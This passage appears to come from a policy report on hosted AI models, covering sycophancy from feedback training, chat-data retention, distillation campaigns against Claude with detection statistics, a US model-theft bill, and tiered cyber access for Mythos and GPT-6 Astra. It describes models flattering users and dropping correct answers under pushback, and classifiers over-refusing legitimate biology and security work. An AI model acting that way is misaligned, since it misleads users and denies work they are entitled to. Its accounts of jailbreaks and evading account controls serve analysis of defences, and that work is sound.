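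No group talked to a neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more apologetic rather than from flattery. The experiments also measured intentions just after one conversation, not what people did later.

A model's agreement can also distort users' beliefs about facts. *SWAY* (2026) summarises research in which sycophantic models made people more confident in their views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions, where models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user objected.

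The most serious reports concern people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 such cases. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, was online for only about four days, so it can't account for all these cases, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. But the reporting suggests that the problem lasted well beyond that update.

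OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when user trials went well. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating. Some users complained that it was colder, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Cheng's results suggest that a company that wants both honest answers and frequent visits will sometimes have to give up one for the other.

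### Whose conversations, and on what terms

Training on feedback requires the provider to keep conversations, often for much longer than it needs to answer a question or investigate misuse. Anthropic, for example, generally did not train its models on consumers' chats until 2025. On 28 August that year, it announced that it would start training on chats from users of Claude's free, Pro and Max plans unless they opted out. To keep using Claude, existing users had to accept or decline by a deadline, and the permission was switched on by default in the notice.

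Anthropic extended storage to five years for users who left the permission on and kept the usual 30 days for those who switched it off. The permission covered new chats and programming sessions, and old ones only if the user resumed them. It did not cover Anthropic's services for businesses or its API. Users could change their minds later, but this would not remove their data from models Anthropic had already trained.

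Companies collect far more data through a setting that is on by default than through one users have to find and turn on. Many people accept whatever a notice proposes, so their consent is weaker evidence of what they want. Users who agree may also be writing about a patient, a colleague or a former partner who never got the notice. Storing conversations for five years rather than 30 days also leaves more for a thief to steal or a court to demand.

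ChatGPT's personal plans also allowed training by default in 2025, with a setting to turn it off. But if a user who had opted out clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train on the whole conversation. A user who clicks thumbs-down to complain about one answer may not expect to share the rest of the conversation.

### Does more feedback make better models?

If feedback improves models, large hosts have a growing advantage, because a better model attracts more users, who supply more feedback. According to Williams and colleagues, users' ratings appeal to providers because they are free, arrive continuously, and let providers adapt the model to different people. The ratings also concern mistakes the current model makes on users' real tasks. OpenAI says public use helps it find subtle problems that its own tests miss.

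There is good evidence that training on human feedback can improve a model a great deal. In the InstructGPT work, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the ratings came from about 40 paid contractors, not from millions of users. OpenAI's customers mainly supplied prompts, which showed the company what people wanted a model to do.

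More ratings also bring diminishing returns. With 10,000 independent comparisons, a provider can estimate to within about one percentage point what share of people prefer one kind of answer to another. A hundred million comparisons would make the estimate more precise but would not correct a bias in what people prefer. Extra ratings help more with rare subjects and languages, where a small host may have hardly any.

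Ratings matter less when software can check the result. In the Bun port, tests showed whether the code worked, regardless of what Sumner thought of the agents' manner. A provider can train on such tasks without asking users for their opinion, although it still has to choose good tasks and write good tests.

OpenAI's post-mortems do not measure how much the thumbs data improved GPT-4o in other respects, so they don't show how large the advantage is. OpenAI's lead in users has not kept competitors away. Anthropic earns more with far fewer users, which would be hard to explain if the volume of consumer feedback determined a model's quality. But revenue is an imperfect measure of quality, and Anthropic's decision to begin training on consumers' chats suggests that it considered the data valuable.

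## The distillation campaigns against Claude: copying a model through its interface

Users of a hosted model have the text of their conversations and can train their own models on it, as the provider can. Developers call this *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, mostly through large networks of fraudulent accounts.

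Shevlane's case for structured access works only if providers can prevent this kind of copying.

### How answers become training data

The simplest method is imitation. A company sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and trains its student to predict them token by token, as it would on human text. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability *p*, the error for that token is −ln *p*, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error. Suppose the teacher always starts a repair job by running the tests. Raising the probability the student gives this first step from 10% to 90% cuts its error from 2.3 to 0.1. With enough varied examples, the student will also tend to run the tests first on programs it has never seen.

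Imitation works better when the answers include the reasoning behind them. The answer to a hard math problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little about how to find it. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and several of the accused companies worked hard to get the full text anyway.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers, as the reward model did for InstructGPT. Grading lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers.

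Finally, the teacher can write tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A programming task needs a description, starting code and tests that check the result. Once the teacher has written these, the student can attempt the task thousands of times without querying the teacher again. The number of exchanges with the teacher is therefore a poor measure of how much training they support.

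With all of these methods, the teacher's weights stay with the host. The copier needs a student model that already works reasonably well, and the chips to train it. The trained student resembles the teacher on the kinds of prompt the copier sent, but may be much worse on others. It also lacks the teacher's safety classifiers, which stay on the host's computers. It may pick up some of the teacher's refusals, unless the copier deletes them from the training data.

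The first provider cannot control what the student model has learned. If the copier then publishes the student's weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, nobody can withdraw them.

### The February allegations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer.

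| Company | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless replies to questions that China censors |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. Hosting lets upgrades reach copiers as quickly as customers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

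Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security, so the three companies were not supposed to have access. They got around this through resellers, known as *transfer stations*, which pass on requests from customers who can't open accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

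The sales ban makes copying harder, but it also creates the market for these resellers. A programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with a website may use the same transfer station as a company that is copying Claude, and Anthropic receives their requests mixed together. Without the ban, many of those programmers would probably have accounts in their own names, and the copiers would stand out more.

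Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy office worker could send in a few months. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

### What the copying may have cost

Anthropic did not publish token counts, so any estimate of the bill depends on assumptions. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens, output costs $25 per million, and each exchange has 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Each exchange then costs 5.5 cents, and 16 million exchanges cost $880,000. If the requests came from agents, which send a long history each time, the input might average 20,000 tokens. Each exchange would then cost 15 cents, and the total would be $2.4 million.

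The companies probably paid less than this, because hosts charge less for text they have recently processed, and Anthropic says the resellers used stolen payment cards and API keys. Even at full price, the bill would be small for a company that trains large models. DeepSeek's share would have been between $8,000 and $23,000, while DeepSeek gave the cost of training its V3 model as $5.6 million. Price is therefore not much of a barrier, and a provider that wants to prevent copying has to control who gets an account and what the answers contain.

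### The September accusations

On 8 September the US government published its own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The three agencies, which handle electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal law enforcement, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They wrote that the Chinese government likely knew about the extraction and that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy.

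In the same week Anthropic published its large misuse report, which names seven companies. For five of them it gives numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
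| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two are MiniMax and SenseTime. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only American models, probably to collect customers' conversations. SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors. A company can therefore train on Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic, and banning accounts does not stop it.

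Under the assumptions above, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost between $8 million and $23 million. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to train three generations of its Qwen models and had Claude help build its training software. Zhipu used Claude to grade answers, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests, so the campaigns used all three methods.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. The customers supplied realistic prompts for free and did not know that their data was going to an American company. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed working passwords from several companies this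 way. Anthropic also read surveillance records submitted by a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who thought they were using Kimi.

This is an extreme case of the problem Solaiman and colleagues describe, in which an interface hides what lies between the user and the model. It also means Anthropic's defence against copying involved reading the private data of people who had never agreed to deal with the company.

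China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, which cites Reuters. A foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of smears. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to the agency's story in Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's claim may well be true, since distillation is common everywhere. But many Chinese models have open weights, so an American company can distil them on its own computers without opening false accounts.

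Anthropic also got little sympathy at home. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes the sceptical reaction in February and notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The critics have a point about consistency, but it has no bearing on whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

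### Does copying explain the rivals' progress?

The evidence that the companies used Claude is stronger than the evidence that it made much difference to their models. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies saw some of the same activity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek without a detailed explanation. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account, as they do with GTG-1002.

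Measuring the effect would require training the same student model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that its own research found distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead. So distillation can improve a small model a lot, with fewer examples than Moonshot or MiniMax collected by February. But R1 was much stronger than the models trained on its examples, and DeepSeek had its full reasoning. A large model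 that is already close to Claude has less to gain, especially if its developer sees only part of Claude's reasoning.

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. That is weak evidence. Billions of tokens is a lot for the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, but developers first train large models on trillions of tokens.

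Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant the updated versions, but GPT-5 would still fall outside their dates. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes its weights for anyone to download.

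The accusation about Kimi K3 is similarly hard to assess. In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable to build the model (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*), and the September advisory repeats the claim. In its own report, Anthropic says that nearly all the requests Moonshot forwarded in the period it examined went to the older Opus models. Fable was also released only in June, the month before K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training, though they might still have mattered there.

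The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, looked at the timing of Chinese progress in an October report. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web version, shows the approximate gap between the best American and the best Chinese model:

| Date | American lead in points |
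|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |

In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before January 2025, while the agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024. If copying was the main cause, much of it must have gone unnoticed earlier, which is possible. The gap in late 2025 might also have been wider without distillation. SCSP concludes that the narrowing does not prove distillation caused it, and that Chinese engineers have made real advances. Its count of 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's disclosures, so it does not independently confirm them.

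Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reaches a similar view, although he wants sanctions against the companies involved. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and treats Moonshot's work on agent swarms as the company's own. He argues that distillation helped Chinese companies get their models started on reasoning, so stopping it would slow their progress but not end it.

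The companies sent 151 million requests, so they must have considered the data useful. It seems most reasonable to conclude that copying has probably saved them months of work on particular skills, but nobody has shown that they couldn't have built competitive models without it. How much copying helped matters for policy because Anthropic uses the campaigns to defend US limits on chip exports. It argues that people wrongly take China's fast progress as proof that the limits have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. If copying explains less of the progress than Anthropic thinks, this argument is weaker.

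### Detecting copying from patterns of traffic

A single prompt sent to collect training data usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any firm might send that. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that pay with the same cards and are active at the same times.

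Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test batches of 1,500 requests instead of single ones. Their program turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that requests about similar things get similar numbers. It then compares the new batch with batches of earlier, ordinary requests by calculating

similarity within the new batch + similarity within the ordinary batch − 2 × similarity between the two

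where each term is an average over pairs of requests. If both batches contain the same mix of subjects, the terms roughly cancel. If the new batch contains hundreds of variations on one subject, its requests resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary ones, and the result rises. The program raises an alarm when the result is higher than it almost ever gets between two ordinary batches. The host doesn't need any examples of copying to set this threshold.

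In tests on 14 combinations of copying and normal traffic, the program caught every batch that consisted only of copying and raised false alarms on 0.3% of the ordinary batches. It caught 93.7% of batches in which one request in ten came from a copier, and 59% when the share was one in twenty. Copiers can therefore sometimes avoid detection by mixing their requests with other people's, but they then collect data more slowly or need more accounts.

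The test used published copying methods, with requests based on Wikipedia text, reading exercises and medical questions. The campaigns against Claude would probably be harder to detect this way. The requests Moonshot forwarded had the variety of normal use because they came from its customers. It spread almost 300,000 of them over 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba, by contrast, averaged about 850 requests per account on its busiest day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate no human customer would keep up.

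Even an accurate detector can accuse mostly innocent people, because honest customers greatly outnumber copiers. Imagine a host with a million accounts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, belong to copiers. The detector catches 99% of the guilty accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It flags 990 guilty accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts are guilty. In general, if *g* is the share of guilty accounts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of flagged accounts that are guilty is

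*gd* / (*gd* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The next table shows how this share changes with fewer false alarms or with a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's.

| Method | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false alarms | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| One test, 0.3% false alarms | 990 | 2,997 | 25% |
| Two independent tests, 1% false alarms each | 980 | 100 | 91% |

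A second source of evidence therefore helps far more than a modest improvement to the first. This supports Anthropic's practice of linking suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of judging each account alone. But real tests are rarely independent. A software company that runs thousands of automated checks from accounts sharing a payment card could fail a test of request patterns and a test of payment methods for the same innocent reason.

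### Defences and what they cost honest users

With so many false alarms, the response to a flag matters as much as the detector. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. The check is usually just a nuisance for an honest customer, but it's worse for one who lacks accepted documents or has good reasons to stay anonymous.

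Summarising the model's reasoning makes it less useful as training data, and Anthropic doesn't have to accuse anyone. But every customer gets the summary instead of the full reasoning, including developers who want to find out why their agent made a mistake. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. Some honest developers edit those parts too, for example to save tokens.

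The US agencies go further and advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful to the copier. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

That condition is hard to meet if the answers become less accurate. In the example above, a host that altered its answers to every flagged account would mislead ten innocent customers for every copier. A law firm would notice if its account were banned and could complain, but it might rely on a slightly wrong summary of a contract. The copier may be in a better position than the firm, because the agencies say the Chinese companies have systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting such countermeasures. Altered answers would also have reached Moonshot's unsuspecting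 customers. Leaving out the intermediate steps of a correct answer is much easier to defend than putting errors into it.

Defending one model can also push a copier to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's stricter safeguards, and then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those had weaker protection. Anthropic and the agencies both propose that companies share what they know about suspicious accounts, but then a customer falsely accused by one host may lose access to several.

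### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

American politicians want to punish the copiers directly. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House on 15 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that have copied closed American models or supplied the fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish the copiers' names. If a committee of government agencies later identified more copiers, it would decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

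The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised use of a model's capabilities to develop or improve another model, if the user gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. The government may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, which again risks false alarms. The bill is aimed mainly at China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. Read literally, that could include a student in Paris who trains a small model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms.

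*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but proposes changes to protect legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers the main objections. Critics argue that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. They also warn that the public list could rest on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks. They suggest limiting the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protecting safety research and open-source development.

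These changes would improve the bill and bring it closer to Fedasiuk's proposal to punish large-scale fraud and leave distillation alone. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because anyone who receives a model's answers can turn them into training data, and that the government already has the legal powers to go after the fraud. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, asks the White House to say which powers it intends to use.

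The bill advanced quickly at first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April. The next day the White House's science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June Huizenga proposed adding the text to a larger bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. But in mid-November Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence package, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Act among the measures.

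A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, has made less progress. Two representatives introduced it on 22 October, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it went to the House science committee. The bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, agree with the industry on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them.

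## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: different access for different customers

Without waiting for Congress to act, providers can sell the public a version of a model with strong safeguards and give a version with weaker ones only to customers they have vetted. This is called *tiered access*, and it can keep the model's most dangerous skills away from copiers and attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on it in 2026, after building models that could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them.

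### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of *zero-days*, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

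Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic made Claude Mythos available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

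On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

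A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the list price of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

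### One set of weights, several versions

Because safety classifiers run separately from the model, a host can offer several versions of it without retraining. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests that show signs of hacking, biology or chemistry, or distillation. Flagged requests go to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. If a programmer asked Fable to speed up a web shop, and then to write a program that breaks into one, Fable would answer the first request and the second would go to Opus, which may well refuse it.

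The host can also set each classifier separately for each group of customers. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off but its cybersecurity safeguards on. A bank's security team would get the opposite combination.

The weakness of this design is that anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers may reach the abilities of Mythos. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, so it tries to make finding them slow and expensive enough that it can detect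 people who are trying.

A thief could also bypass the classifiers by stealing a vetted customer's login. This is a serious risk given how often attackers stole API keys in 2026, which is why the admission rules cover passwords and keys in such detail.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI uses both separate classifiers and separately trained models. Since August 2026, its programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, has had two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces the screening of security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models with further training in security work. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was trained from GPT-5.6 Sol and has its own weights.

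The separate weights are needed because a model can refuse a request even when no classifier blocks it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with requests such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
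| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference in this test, because Sol's training made it refuse this kind of work anyway. The test was not designed to measure everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware, where Blue may help far more.

The extra training had a clearer effect on which requests the model would carry out than on its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but Sol did better in a harder test under the standard limit on steps. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

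On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level it calls Critical. Under OpenAI's August definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. At first only vetted Daybreak participants could use Astra. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, other users were frustrated, and Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

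Most customers would get Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI kept the full cybersecurity functions for a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the companies and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model would help defenders without undue risk.

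That expansion had not gone far by the end of November. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, Blue by itself still gave customers Astra with standard safeguards. The customer's organisation needed approval for Red to get fewer refusals, including from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber required a separate approval as well as Red.

### The admission rules

Anthropic replaced its invitation-based system with a three-tier one on 6 October. Its earlier Cyber Verification Program had offered vetted customers a single level of reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. The new version also includes Mythos models, and existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

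| Level | Who can apply | Permitted work | Users and review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking flaws | No default limit; two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on their own systems, writing exploits | Up to 75; two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25; no target |
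| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing patches | – |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research on flaws | – |

Anthropic's lowest tier requires individuals to show a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Customers must also replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier no longer accepts long-lived keys.

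Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that attacking systems is their job. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller one needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Its staff must pass background checks and use devices the firm controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

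Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a separate approval. The clients may receive finished results but may not prompt the model. If they could, one approved firm could pass the model's abilities on to any number of unvetted firms. OpenAI likewise bans customers from reselling Daybreak access.

### Missed attacks and refused customers

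Since attackers and defenders may send the same request, a provider has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful one and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Answering costs *pH* on average, while blocking costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

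Suppose answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. The provider should then block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests just above that threshold come from honest people.

The formula also explains the two other parts of the system. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model lowers *C*, because the customer still gets an answer, so the provider can justify blocking more requests. Vetting lowers *p*. If one in 200 members of the public who ask for a certain exploit would misuse it, but only one in 20,000 vetted testers would, the provider should block the request from the public and answer it for the testers, even though the wording is the same. However, nobody knows *p* or *H* precisely for an attack that has not happened yet.

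Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At first it blocked almost all biology requests, including people's questions about their own lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful requests with advice from outside experts, made new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable for much of their work.

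The companies have published these figures on their safeguards:

| Model | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Sessions in which any request went to the weaker model | Under 5% |
| Fable 5, July | Attempts blocked with one reported jailbreak | Over 99% |
| Fable 5, August | Change in biology requests sent to the weaker model | About 85% fewer |
| Fable 5.1, September | Change in legitimate cybersecurity requests blocked | 60% fewer |
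| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prohibited cyber requests refused in jailbreak tests | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prohibited cyber requests refused in jailbreak tests | 91.5% |

None of these gives the share of a security team's legitimate requests that a model will refuse, which is the number the team would most want. A 60% reduction means little without the starting rate. The 5% figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses, so the rate among security professionals could be many times higher. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

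The Astra figures, from The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*, are a large improvement, but some prohibited requests still get through. If 8.5% do and each attempt is independent, someone who makes eight attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸). A real attack needs many answers, and repeated attempts give the host a reason to look at the account, so a classifier works much better alongside monitoring than alone.

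The July change to Fable 5 shows how little a stricter setting may achieve. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Their report led to the government order that took Fable offline in June. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The classifier therefore interrupted honest programmers more often over the summer, even though an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Two months after the July change, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search for flaws, though not to develop exploits.

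Outside the blocked subjects, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. On a set of scientific tasks for agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 75.3% for the model without the safeguards and 74.6% for the otherwise identical Fable 5.2.

### What a head start is worth

The argument for giving defenders a strong model first is that existing software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and a flaw repaired today is no use to an attacker next year. Others will eventually build models as capable as Mythos Preview, and some will publish the weights. Each month that only defenders have such a model should therefore reduce what attackers can do when they get one.

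Defenders' head start depends on how far behind other developers are. AISI has found that the leading Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap in general ability at about four months. If AISI's range holds, open-weight models would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026, counting from its announcement. Both estimates are based on past models, and an unusually large advance could take longer to match.

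Restricting a model may lengthen the delay, because companies cannot distill answers they never receive. Anthropic's report that Zhipu gave up on Fable's cybersecurity skills supports this, although Zhipu then turned to older models. Other closed developers are harder to hold back. OpenAI rated Astra Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had sold Astra without safeguards, Anthropic's restriction would have lost much of its value.

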